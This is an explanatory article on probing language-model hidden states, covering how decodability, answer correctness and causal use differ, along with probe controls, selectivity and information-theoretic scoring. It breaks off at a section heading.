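# When does what can be read inside a language model predict whether it answers correctly?

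## Reading a fact from a model's activations, and three different claims about it

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. To make each prediction, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, which have no labels to show what they represent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) ranks probing among the most widely used tools for finding out what information activations carry. In probing, a researcher trains a small classifier, called a probe, to recover some property of the text from the activations alone, such as a word's part of speech or which object in a described scene is on the left.

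Probes can often recover a fact from a model's activations, but this doesn't show that the model will answer a question about that fact correctly, or that a correct answer depends on what the probe found. For example, a probe may easily recover that the dog is on the left, yet the model can still answer incorrectly when asked where the dog is. It can also answer correctly without using the information the probe found.

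### From a text to an answer

Suppose a model reads "The dog is left of the cat. The cat is below the table" and is then asked what is left of the cat. The right answer is "dog", and the obvious wrong one is "table". Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026) gave several models descriptions like this one in *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*.

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe what happens next as a running sum. Each token's vector passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block adds information from that token and the tokens before it, and then a feed-forward block adds the result of a further computation on that vector alone. A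 token's vector after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies a model with 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers each, so the word "cat" has 32 hidden states in that model, one after each layer.

Attention only looks backwards. The hidden state at "dog" in the first sentence cannot depend on the cat, because the cat comes later. Only the last position has access to the whole input, and the answer comes from there. The model multiplies the last token's final hidden state by a matrix, the unembedding matrix, which gives one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

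P(token *i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

If "dog" gets a logit of 9 and "table" a logit of 7, the answer margin is 2, and "dog" is about 7.4 times as probable as "table" (e² ≈ 7.4). If the margin were negative, "table" would be more probable.

### What a probe is

To build a probe for the object on the left of the cat, a researcher would go through roughly these steps:

1. Write many descriptions in which different objects stand to the left of the cat, and label each with the right object.
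2. Run the model on every description and save the hidden state at one chosen layer and token.
3. Fit the probe on part of this collection. Only the probe's own weights change; the model stays fixed.
4. Score the probe on descriptions that played no part in the fitting.
5. Do the same at the other layers, with a fresh probe for each.

The simplest probe is linear. It computes softmax(*Wh* + *b*), where *h* is the hidden state and *W* and *b* are learned weights, so it can only take weighted sums of the numbers in *h* and compare them.

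Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced these classifiers under the name "probes" and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a network. They worked on image classifiers, and their probes predicted the same classes as the networks themselves. In ResNet-50, the probe's error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block they measured. Similar work on language had already begun, and Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical survey of the method, traces it to 2015 studies that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. A good score means something different in this work, because an image model's last layer has to separate the classes, while a language model may not use a part of speech that a probe finds in it. Belinkov also criticizes researchers for taking good scores to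 show the "quality", "readability" or "usability" of a representation, often without defining these words.

The labels a researcher chooses determine what a probe is about. A content probe recovers a fact that the question is about. In the running example, its label is "dog", which comes from the text and doesn't depend on the model's answer. Probes for whether a finished statement is true are also content probes. *No Answer Needed* (2025) contrasts them with its own question-only probes. A correctness probe recovers whether the model's own answer is or will be right, so getting its labels requires running the model and marking its answers.

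Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained correctness probes on hidden states from the end of a maths or coding prompt, before the model began its answer. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small maths model, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.84 on the maths problems. (AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a random success above a random failure; guessing gives 0.5.) A baseline based only on question length reached 0.61, and one based on word frequencies reached 0.64. The probe could achieve its score without having found any fact about the problem. Lugoloobi and colleagues interpret the signal as a measure of how hard the problem is for that particular model. A correctness probe for the spatial questions could likewise do well by detecting long or tangled descriptions, without detecting where the dog is.

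### Decodable by what?

Decodability is how well a stated kind of probe recovers a property from hidden states on held-out data. Without stating the kind of probe, decodability tells us little, because a powerful enough program could work out the answer from the raw letters of the text about the dog and the cat. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) shows that, under a very mild assumption, a model's word vectors hold exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence.

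Layers differ in how easily information can be extracted from them. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with two representations of a lion, a photograph and raw data. The raw data contains more information, but only the photograph would help someone facing the lion. Because how easily information can be extracted also depends on the probe, *Conditional probing* (2021) fixes a probe family (the set of functions the probe may choose from) before measuring anything.

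Researchers disagree about which family of probe to use. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* argues for the best-performing probe available, because information counts as present however hard it is to extract. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) reports the common worry that a larger probe may learn the task itself. A simple probe seems better for predicting the model's answers, since the model's next layer also begins by taking weighted sums of the hidden state. But *Decoding the Brain*, a critique of the same practice in neuroscience, points out that linear classifiers are "informationally greedy" too, meaning that they will use any difference between two conditions, whether or not the system under study uses it. A low score is also weak evidence that the fact is absent, because the hidden state may contain it in a form that this probe cannot extract.

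### Three claims, and the evidence each needs

If a linear probe at layer 14 identifies the right object on 90% of new descriptions, that supports only the claim that the fact can be decoded from the hidden states there. This claim requires a held-out score that beats suitable baselines, such as the same probe on an untrained copy of the model. Diego-Simón and colleagues report such a comparison for descriptions of scenes. Their probe learns a linear map into a space where the distance between two objects should show how closely they are related in the scene, and the direction from one to the other should show the type of relation, such as "left of". On unseen scenes in the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, the rank correlation between the probe's distances and the true ones peaked at about 0.80, and the correlation for relation types peaked at about 0.50 to 0.70, both around layers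 12 to 15. Both were near zero on a randomly initialised copy.

Whether decodability goes with right answers is a separate matter. To find out, a study has to score the probe and the model's answers on the same questions and correlate the two. Diego-Simón and colleagues put one question about each of 500 scenes to the model, recorded the logit of the correct answer, and found that it tended to be higher where the probe's picture of the scene was more accurate. (With a correctness probe this claim and the decodability claim collapse into one, because the property it decodes *is* success.)

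The strongest claim is that the model uses the fact to answer, meaning that its answer depends on the fact through the representation that encodes it. Suppose someone edited the hidden state so that it encoded the table as the object left of the cat, and changed nothing else. If the model uses this representation, its answer should change from "dog" to "table". An answer that turns into nonsense shows only that the edit did damage. Editing the text instead is not enough, because a new text changes both the hidden state and the answer, even if the model produces the answer some other way, such as by naming the first object mentioned. Evidence of use therefore has to come from intervening on the hidden state itself, by removing the fact, steering it or swapping it. Diego-Simón and colleagues used steering, and the probability of the correct answer shifted, most strongly in the middle layers.

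Philosophers make a similar distinction. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses criteria by Harding, who requires that the activations carry information about a property, that the system use this information for the task, and that misrepresentation be possible, so that a wrong representation can explain a wrong answer. The 2025 paper drops the last requirement, partly because a mostly inaccurate representation can still support reliable success within a narrow task. Correlation between probe errors and wrong answers can therefore fail to show that a model uses a representation. For example, a model that only has to tell left from right could answer perfectly from an internal map with all its distances wrong. Its probe errors would then be of little help in predicting its answers, even though it uses the map every time.

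A model may also make little use of a fact that can be decoded from its activations. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) used linear maps to recover which category a word belongs to, with an accuracy of roughly 0.5 to 0.9 across four models. In Qwen3 14B, one of the four, the directions these maps used often had only a weak effect on the words the model predicted.

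*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examines which parts of a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct affect the model's answers. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained for the purpose, to split the model's hidden states into thousands of components, or features. Of the 100 features most aligned with the probe, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's True/False output was most sensitive. Deleting features from this overlap flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were deleted. Deleting features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, still more than the 1% flipped by deleting random features. The probe direction as a whole does affect the model's behaviour, but the probe's weights alone don't show which parts of it are responsible.

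*Decoding the Brain* cites a starker case from neuroscience, a brain-scanning study that decoded visual motion with 86% accuracy from the primary visual cortex but only 65% from the area that specialises in motion.

### What could lie behind a correlation

Suppose a content probe scores well and the model answers better where the probe does better. At least four causal arrangements would produce this pattern.

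The claim most people have in mind is that the model builds a hidden state from the text that represents who is left of whom, then uses that state to produce its answer. On this view, a poor representation leads to worse answers.

Or a third factor, a confound, improves both the hidden state and the answer: hidden state ← short, simple text → answer. A description of three objects may be easier to encode than one of eight, and also easier to answer questions about, whatever method the model uses to answer. In two of the five domains that Diego-Simón and colleagues tested, adding just two entities to the description cut the probe's score for relation types by more than half. They therefore normalised the probe errors within each scene before correlating them with the answers. Text difficulty can also confound correctness probes. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States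 Before Generation* (2026), prompt length alone predicted whether a model's program would pass its tests with an AUROC of 0.66, compared with 0.88 for the probe. To stop the probe from relying on length, the study fitted a straight line to predict each dimension of the hidden state from length, then subtracted the prediction. This removes the linear effect of length, but other sources of difficulty remain.

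A probe can also pick up an answer that the model has already chosen. This is almost guaranteed at the last token of the last layer, because the logits are one matrix multiplication away from that hidden state and a linear probe for "dog" can learn the same weights. The probe's correctness will then match the model's almost perfectly, but this correlation does not show how the model reached its answer. An intervention does not by itself rule out that the probe is reading an answer already chosen. Deleting "dog" from the last hidden state will certainly change the model's answer, but only because it removes the answer itself, not the spatial relation.

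Timing helps here because a token cannot attend to later tokens, so a hidden state from before the question cannot depend on which question follows. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) uses timing to study the choice itself, testing whether the winning option of a multiple-choice question is already present before the token that emits the answer. The source of the labels also helps. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (Dimofte, Bau and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on models that move an agent through a grid, using two sets of labels: the move the model would make if it had to answer at that moment, and the side on which the goal really lay. A probe for the move recovers the model's decision, good or bad, while one for the goal's side has to match the grid even where the model has it wrong.

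Finally, the probe may work the fact out itself. The hidden states might carry little more than which words occurred and in what order, and a flexible probe with enough training data could assemble "the dog is left of the cat" from those pieces even though the model never did. Barez and colleagues distinguish between a property that is computable from a representation and one that is encoded in it. If the fact is only computable, that alone gives no reason to expect the probe's score to predict whether the model answers correctly. But a text that is easy for the probe is probably easy for the model too, in which case the probe's score and the model's accuracy would still be correlated.

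## Scoring how well a layer represents a fact

A probe can score equally well whether the hidden states already represent a fact or the probe itself computes it. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to choose the labels, token, layer and type of probe carefully, then run controls that rule out simpler explanations of a good score.

### Labels, tokens and layers

"Where things are" is too vague a property to probe for. "Whether the dog is to the left or to the right of the cat" is better, because it has two possible labels and the correct one can be determined from the text. But the labels may still correlate with something else. If most descriptions are worded like "The dog is left of the cat" and few like "The cat is right of the dog", the object on the left is nearly always mentioned first, and a probe that detects order of mention will appear to detect spatial position.

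Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, faced this problem with statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". The truth of their city statements correlated at 0.85 with the log probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned to them, so a probe trained on these statements might detect probable text instead of truth. They therefore added negated statements. The correlation for these was −0.63, because the model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country after "The city of Paris is not in". A probe that detected probable text would tend to mislabel the negated statements.

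The chosen token must come late enough for the fact to be available. In "The dog is left of the cat", no token before "cat" can carry the whole relation. Marks and Tegmark looked for a suitable token by copying hidden states from a run on a true statement into a run on a false one and measuring how far this moved the output towards "TRUE". One group of hidden states that had an effect lay over the end of the statement and its full stop, and they trained their probes at the full stop. At the last word, the largest differences between hidden states sometimes reflected the word itself, so statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or false.

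To choose a layer, researchers usually either train a probe at every layer and keep the best, or take a layer near the middle. Accuracy often peaks there, as it did for every model and dataset in *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), another study of true and false statements. In November 2026, Dimofte and colleagues tested a way to choose without training any probes, using their models that move an agent through a grid. For each layer *l*, they estimated how a small change to the hidden state changes the hidden state at the last layer, averaged over many inputs. This average is a matrix, *J*ₗ. Multiplying a hidden state *h* by *J*ₗ, and then by the unembedding matrix *W*ᵤ, gives a score for each token that the model is disposed to produce. They then added up the probabilities of several hundred tokens to do with direction, such as "left" and its translations, and called the logarithm of this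 sum "loudness":

loudness(*h*) = log Σ softmax(*W*ᵤ *J*ₗ *h*)ᵥ, summed over the direction tokens *v*

In GPT-OSS-20B, average loudness peaked at layer 15, but a full sweep found that layer 17 was best. A linear probe for the agent's next move had a balanced accuracy, which weights each class equally, of 0.818 at layer 17 and 0.800 at layer 15. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the loudest layer was also the best for both kinds of probe. But accuracy in GPT-OSS-20B hardly changed between layers 11 and 20, and Dimofte and colleagues conclude that picking the loudest layer was not clearly better than picking the middle one.

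The choice of token mattered more. At every layer of GPT-OSS-20B, probes scored 0.12 to 0.16 higher at the loudest tokens than at random ones. This is weak evidence for a general rule, because the study covers only one environment and its probes could decode only one signal well.

### Logistic regression and the mass-mean probe

For a property with two values, the usual linear probe is logistic regression:

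P(left | *h*) = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Fitting means finding the weights *w* and the offset *b* that minimize the average of −log P(correct label), usually with a penalty on large weights. In a typical example, *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) takes hidden states at the final token, subtracts their mean, drops *b*, and trains for 1,000 steps with a weight decay of 0.1 on 70% of the data, leaving 30% for testing.

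The mass-mean probe needs no optimisation. It takes the average hidden state for each class and uses the difference between the averages as its direction:

θ = μ(left) − μ(right)

P(left | *h*) = σ(θ·*h*)

Marks and Tegmark proposed it because logistic regression can miss the direction in which a fact moves the hidden state. Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers. The fact adds 1 to the first number for "left" and subtracts 1 for "right". The length of the description, measured as its difference *s* from the average, adds *s* to the second number but also *s*/2 to the first:

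*h* = (±1 + *s*/2, *s*)

If descriptions in the two classes have the same average length, length cancels out of the difference between the means, so θ points along the first number, the only one the fact affects. Logistic regression instead finds weights proportional to (1, −½), because subtracting half the second number removes the effect of length and leaves ±1. It classifies every description correctly, while the mass-mean probe makes mistakes when *s* is above 2 or below −2.

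Logistic regression is better for testing whether the fact can be decoded, and the mass-mean direction is a better guess at what to edit when intervening. When new data resemble the training data, Marks and Tegmark correct for interference by using σ(θᵀΣ⁻¹*h*), where θ is the mass-mean direction and Σ is the covariance of the hidden states within the classes. They report that mass-mean probes classified about as accurately as logistic regression and that their directions had more effect on the models' outputs.

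A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) is a more flexible probe. It is a small neural network that computes softmax(*W*₂ ReLU(*W*₁*h*)), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. More flexible probes don't always score better, and in *How Context Shapes Truth*, MLPs did worse than logistic regression.

### Simple probes or the strongest probe

The argument for using simple probes is that a flexible probe may learn the task itself, as Hewitt and Liang (2019) explain in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*.

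*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* rejects the distinction between learning the task and finding the fact. It treats probing as an attempt to estimate the mutual information between a property *T* and a representation *R*, meaning how much knowing *R* reduces uncertainty about *T*. For any probe *q*,

I(*T*; *R*) ≥ H(*T*) − H_q(*T* | *R*)

Here H(*T*) is the uncertainty about the property before seeing the hidden state, and H_q(*T* | *R*) is the probe's average loss. Every probe gives a lower bound on the information, and a better probe gives a tighter one, so there is no reason to limit the probe's complexity.

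Mutual information is the wrong quantity for predicting answers, even though the inequality is sound. The same paper's theorem shows that the hidden states contain as much information about the property as the sentence does. Every layer would then have the same true score, so the score couldn't predict which answers are right. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about maths problems. The question already determines the answer, so no uncertainty remains in Shannon's sense, but models differ in whether they can extract the answer. A score meant to predict right answers therefore has to reflect how easily the fact can be extracted, which means limiting the probe.

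Nobody knows the right limit, though. *Conditional probing* treats the probe family as a hypothesis about how the model encodes the property, which is a good reason to choose the family before seeing the results. Reporting results for both a linear probe and an MLP, as Dimofte and colleagues do, at least shows how much they depend on the choice of probe.

### What to hold out

Splitting the descriptions at random usually puts the same objects and sentence patterns in both the training and test sets. A probe may then learn that forks tend to be on the left, and do well on new descriptions of forks. Holding out entities, so that no object in the test set appears in training, rules this out. Holding out whole structures, such as negated sentences or chains of three objects, tests whether the probe depends on a particular template. Levinstein and Herrmann, cited by Marks and Tegmark, found that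 one set of truth probes failed on statements containing "not".

Hidden states from the same text should also stay together when the data is split. Dimofte and colleagues split their data by reasoning chain, the text a model writes before choosing a move. The side the goal is on stays the same throughout a chain, so hundreds of tokens from one chain count for little more than one independent example. They tested this label in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 40 held-out chains, only nine of which had the goal on the left.

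Choosing the best layer can inflate a score even when the split is clean. With 500 test questions and a true accuracy of 75%, chance alone moves the measured accuracy by about two percentage points either way. If 32 layers were all equally good and their errors were independent, the best of them would appear about four points better than it is. In practice, neighbouring layers make similar errors, so the inflation is smaller, but it doesn't disappear. Nesting the choice of layer inside the training data avoids it:

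1. Set aside a fifth of the descriptions.
2. Use only the rest to compare layers, and to choose the token and the penalty on the weights if these are open too.
3. Refit the probe at the chosen layer on all of the rest, then score it once on the fifth set aside.
4. Repeat with each other fifth set aside, and average the five scores.

The five rounds may pick different layers, which is worth reporting because it shows how strongly the data support any one layer. Loudness uses no labels, so it also avoids the problem of favouring a layer that happens to suit the test labels.

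### Shuffled labels, control tasks and selectivity

The simplest control is to shuffle the labels among the descriptions and train the probe again. Held-out accuracy should fall to chance, and if it doesn't, something has leaked from the test set into training. But shuffling breaks every link between the labels and the descriptions, including the link to order of mention, so passing this test doesn't rule out that the probe relies on a surface cue.

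Shuffling labels only among examples that share a cue can test whether a probe relies on that cue alone. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would lead to the right answer when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early a state came. The study therefore shuffled the labels only among states at the same position, which kept the link between position and success but removed any others. All 50 of the main probes beat this control, by an average AUROC difference of 0.284 in the Llama model tested and 0.263 in the Qwen model, so position alone can't explain their success.

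Hewitt and Liang's control tasks address memorisation. They worked on parts of speech, where a probe can get far by remembering individual words. For example, as *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains, it can learn that "walk" is a verb without detecting the word's role in the sentence. A control task gives every word a random tag and keeps that tag wherever the word appears. The probe can then succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

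selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

For the spatial example, a control task could give each pair of objects a random label, "left" or "right", whatever the description says about them. Suppose that each pair appears in its usual order in 90% of the descriptions, and that two probes get these (invented) scores:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
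|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 89% | 60% | 29 points |
| MLP | 93% | 91% | 2 points |

The MLP is more accurate, but its score is worse evidence that the hidden states encode the relation. Its control score shows that it can memorise nearly all the pairs, and memorising their usual order would be enough to score about 90% on the real task. The linear probe does little better than guessing on the control task, so its 89% on the real task is much less likely to come from memorisation. Rewriting the descriptions so that each pair appears equally often in both orders would be better still. Memorising pairs would then not help, so even the MLP's score would be informative.

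Hewitt and Liang found a similar pattern in ELMo, an older network that produces a vector for each word in context. A linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and scored 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. An MLP was only 0.1 points more accurate on the real task but scored 92.8% on the control task, for a selectivity of 4.5. Shrinking the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Selectivity and accuracy also ranked ELMo's layers in opposite order, since the linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4).

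Hewitt and Liang themselves acknowledge that this reversal may occur because words are easier to identify from the first layer. If so, selectivity depends on the representation as well as on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) presses this objection, questioning the assumption that only the probe can account for success on random labels. Its own method scored 74.48% on a control task and would have counted as the least selective probe in the study, although the study's other tests suggested the opposite.

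A control task tests only for the kind of memorisation built into it, so a highly selective probe for "left" could still be detecting which object came first. Barez and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that high selectivity indicates that a representation "genuinely encodes" the property.

### Comparing with simpler or untrained representations

A researcher can also give the probe a poorer representation instead of changing the labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* compares each word's vector in context with one that depends only on which word it is. For parts of speech, the vectors from BERT, another older language model, gave higher estimates than the control in only five of eleven languages, so most of what the probe needed was in the words themselves. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) shows that controlling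 the labels and controlling the representation are equivalent if the control is randomised.

Subtracting a baseline's score can mislead if a layer has lost what the baseline contains but gained something else. *Conditional probing* avoids this by giving the baseline *B* to both probes and adding the hidden state *h* to only one of them:

score([*B*; *h*]) − score([*B*; 0])

In RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, the conditional score showed that only the part-of-speech information already available from the input words faded in later layers, while the information that came from context lasted much deeper into the network. Ordinary baseline subtraction had suggested that part-of-speech information faded overall.

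An untrained model is a stricter baseline than chance, since even random layers mix information from neighbouring words. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) kept ELMo's trained word vectors but replaced the weights above them with random ones. A probe on the first random layer still identified parts of speech with 95.7% accuracy, against 97.8% for the trained network. For the semantic relation between two phrases, the scores were 69.1% and 75.2%. Training the layers above the word vectors therefore added only 2.1 and 6.1 points, and the rest of each score came from the word vectors, the architecture and the probe. The polar probe's scores on an untrained Llama are unusually low by comparison, at near zero, so the architecture and the probe probably contribute little to its scores on the trained model.

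### Scores in bits

Accuracy ignores how confident a probe is and how much training it needed. Two other scores, both in bits, take these into account.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure how much a restricted family of predictors *V* can gain from seeing the input. They define the uncertainty about *Y* that remains after seeing *X* as the lowest average loss that any member *f* of the family can reach:

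H_V(*Y* | *X*) = inf over *f* in *V* of E[−log *f*[*X*](*Y*)]

Usable information is the drop from the uncertainty without the input:

I_V(*X* → *Y*) = H_V(*Y* | ∅) − H_V(*Y* | *X*)

If "left" and "right" are equally common, uncertainty starts at 1 bit. A linear probe with an average held-out loss of 0.4 bits then shows about 0.6 bits of usable information.

If *V* contains every possible function, this becomes ordinary mutual information. If *V* is restricted, computation can create usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains everything the plain text does but is useless to a reader who can't decrypt it. Similarly, a model's layers can make a fact available to a linear probe that could not have found it in the raw text.

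The measure also has a version for single items, which *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes. It compares the probability of the right label with and without the hidden state:

PVI(*h* → *y*) = −log₂ *f*[∅](*y*) + log₂ *f*′[*h*](*y*)

Here *f* is the predictor without the hidden state, and *f*′ is the predictor with it. If the probe gives the right label a probability of 0.9, the item scores about 0.85 bits. If that probability is 0.2, the item scores −1.32 bits, meaning that ignoring the hidden state would have been better. Each question gets a graded score instead of the right-or-wrong mark used for accuracy.

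Voita and Titov's description length adds the effort of finding the pattern. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send in as few bits as possible. If they already shared a probe *p*, the cost would be

L = −Σᵢ log₂ *p*(*yᵢ* | *hᵢ*)

But Bob has no trained probe, so the cost of conveying one has to count too. The online code does this by sending the labels in blocks. The first *t*₁ labels, with *K* possible values, cost log₂ *K* bits each. Alice and Bob then both train a probe on the labels sent so far, use it to encode the next block, and retrain:

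L_online = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σᵢ log₂ *pᵢ*(labels in block *i*+1 | hidden states in block *i*+1)

where *pᵢ* is the probe trained on the first *i* blocks. Suppose there are 1,000 left/right labels, sent in blocks of 100, 300 and 600. At a clear layer, the second block might cost 0.4 bits per label and the third 0.3, for a total of 100 + 120 + 180 = 400 bits. At a murky layer, the costs might be 0.95 and 0.5, for a total of 685 bits. Probes at both layers could reach the same accuracy in the end, but the murky layer needs more examples to get there.

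The variational code charges for the probe's weights directly:

L_var = KL(β ‖ α) − E Σᵢ log₂ *p*_θ(*yᵢ* | *hᵢ*)

Here α is a distribution over the weights θ that Alice and Bob agree on beforehand, β is the distribution after training, and E is the average over β. The first term measures how far training moves the distribution from α to β, so it is larger for a complicated probe.

Both codes revealed a difference that accuracy missed. An MLP probe on ELMo's context-free word vectors was more accurate on the control task, which uses random tags, than on real parts of speech (96.3% against 93.7%). But with the variational code, the random tags took 267 kilobits to send and the real tags only 163, because the probe had to be much larger to memorise the random ones. Description length was also more stable across random seeds. Changing the seed could reverse the accuracy ranking of ELMo's two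 upper layers, but their description lengths stayed well apart.

Both scores still require choosing a probe family, and neither distinguishes a spatial relation from a surface cue that is equally easy to learn.

### Does the probe read the sum or compute it?

In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) tested directly whether a probe works out the answer itself. They had Gemma 2 2B IT, a small model, add pairs of three-digit numbers and took its hidden states at the equals sign, just before it answered. Using 800 additions, half of which the model got wrong, they trained some probes to predict the first digit of the model's answer and others to predict the first digit of the correct answer.

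The form of the probe made a large difference. A probe that computed a single number, *w*·*h* + *b*, and rounded it to get the digit did badly at every layer. Logistic regression with separate weights for each digit predicted the model's digit with about 92% accuracy in the last layers, as did a circular probe, which projects the hidden state onto a plane and converts its angle into a digit. In deeper layers the digits lay roughly around a circle, which these two probes can fit better than a probe that places the digits along a line. Logistic regression and the failed probe are both linear in the hidden state, so reporting only that "a linear probe failed" would have been misleading.

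Probes for the correct digit also passed 90% accuracy in the deeper layers. A probe that only read off the model's answer would have been right about half the time, because the model got half of the additions wrong. But the probes might have found the two numbers and added them themselves. To check, Sun and colleagues trained MLPs at layer 5 to recover the numbers' digits, which they did with 88% to 100% accuracy, depending on the digit. If the probes were doing the addition, they should have been able to predict the result at layer 5 too, but they could do so accurately only in much deeper layers.

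This counts against the idea that the probes computed the answer entirely by themselves, but it doesn't show that the model represented the complete answer. Sun and colleagues think it more likely that the probes refine partial, noisy information about the result. Deeper layers might also encode the two numbers in a form that is easier to add. And because there were only 560 training examples, a probe that failed to learn addition at layer 5 might have learned it with more data. The test is still worth reusing. In the spatial example, it would mean checking whether the objects and the relation word can be decoded several layers before the relation itself.

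Most correctness probes trained on the same hidden states predicted with over 90% accuracy whether the model's digit would be right. When applied without retraining to steps in word problems, the probes were about 85% accurate.

### Scores for different properties share no scale

Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, probed wav2vec2, a speech model. At the best layer for each property, their probes identified the speaker with a balanced accuracy of 94.5% and the phone (the individual speech sound) with 70.3%. The two tasks differ in their number of classes, baselines and difficulty, so the higher score for speakers doesn't show that the model represents speakers better than sounds. Even after adjusting for the number of classes, the scores aren't on a common scale.

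To compare properties, Shen and colleagues reversed the direction of the probe. Their encoding probe is a linear regression that predicts the hidden state from a set of known features, including the speaker, the phone and the acoustics of the recording. They measure the share of the variation in the hidden states that it fails to explain:

UV = SS_res / SS_tot = 1 − R²

SS_res is the sum of squared errors, and SS_tot is the total variation. Removing one feature and refitting shows how much that feature contributes beyond the others. In wav2vec2, removing the phone feature raised the unexplained variance more than removing the speaker feature did, the opposite of what one would expect from the decoding scores. In a version trained further to identify speakers, probes still decoded phones from the top layers well above the baseline, although phones explained almost none of the variation in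 those layers.

In an encoding probe, a feature's measured contribution depends on how richly the researcher describes the feature, and a linear regression can miss non-linear encoding. A large contribution is also not evidence that the model uses the feature, because the model's answer may depend on a direction that accounts for very little of the variation. For predicting answers, it is safest to compare scores for the same property, from the same kind of probe, on the same questions. If a layer scores 90% for "left of" and 70% for "above", those scores alone don't establish that it represents "left of" better, and they give no reason to expect more right answers about it.

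## Scoring the answers, and where a decodable answer gets lost

To find out whether a probe does better on the questions a model answers correctly, a researcher has to score the answers as carefully as the probe. There are several ways to score answers, and they can give different results for the same model on the same question.

### Ways to score one answer

Free-form accuracy is closest to ordinary use. The model writes its reply, and a person, a program or another model marks it. Forced choice compares only the answers on a list of candidates and picks the one with the highest logit. The probability of the right answer and the answer margin are continuous, so they also distinguish a narrow success from an easy one.

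Suppose a model is asked what is to the left of the cat, and the right answer is "dog". Its probabilities for the next token are 0.60 for "The", 0.30 for "dog" and 0.04 for "table". Forced choice between the two objects picks "dog", with a margin of about 2 (the natural logarithm of 0.30/0.04). But the written reply starts with "The", and it will be marked wrong if it continues "The cat is below the table". Now suppose that on another question, where "dog" is also right, "dog" gets 0.45 and "table" gets 0.50. The right answer is more probable than before, but forced choice picks "table" and the margin is slightly negative.

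The margin is often the most useful of these to compare with a probe, because it isn't affected by how much probability goes to words like "The". It only works if the candidates differ in their first token. *RepProbe* (Khoshnoodi and Bargal, 2026) tested whether video language models can count repeated actions. The numbers 10 to 19 all began with the token "1", so the researchers also compared the words "one" to "twenty". The prompt also has to get the model to answer. *Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal and colleagues, 2026) used prompts such as 'The last letter of the word "cat" is' and compared the logits of the 26 letters. Larger models tended to continue the sentence instead of answering, so the researchers put three worked examples in the prompt whenever they scored answers.

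Open questions have no fixed list of candidate answers, so in *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 answers to each question, added the correct one if it was missing, and had another model judge whether each was correct. They then compared correct answers with incorrect ones in pairs. Their measure, *K*, is the share of pairs in which the correct answer has the higher score. The scores can come from any method, including a probe.

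One of their questions was which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. With two correct answers and four incorrect ones, there were eight pairs to rank, and Gemma 2 9B did very differently depending on the score:

| Score | Top answer | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | BMW | 3 of 8 |
| Same, adjusted for length | BMW | 2 of 8 |
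| Probability of "True" when asked if the answer is correct | BMW Group and Volvo Buses, tied | 5 of 8 |
| Probe on the hidden state | Volvo Buses | 8 of 8 |

### Ranking and threshold

For yes/no questions, AUC (also called AUROC) is the share of pairs, each with one trial whose correct answer is yes and one whose correct answer is no, in which the yes trial scores higher. The score can be a probe's output or the model's own margin, which here is the logit of YES minus the logit of NO, regardless of which answer is correct.

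In six invented trials, the three whose right answer is yes have margins of 5, 4 and 2.5, and the three whose right answer is no have margins of 3, 2 and 1. The yes trial has the larger margin in eight of the nine yes-no pairs, so the AUC is 0.89. But all six margins are above zero, so the model answers YES every time and gets only half the trials right. If it answered YES only when the margin was above 2.2, it would get five of the six right. The AUC would still be 0.89, because moving the threshold doesn't change the order of the trials.

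### A model that always answers YES

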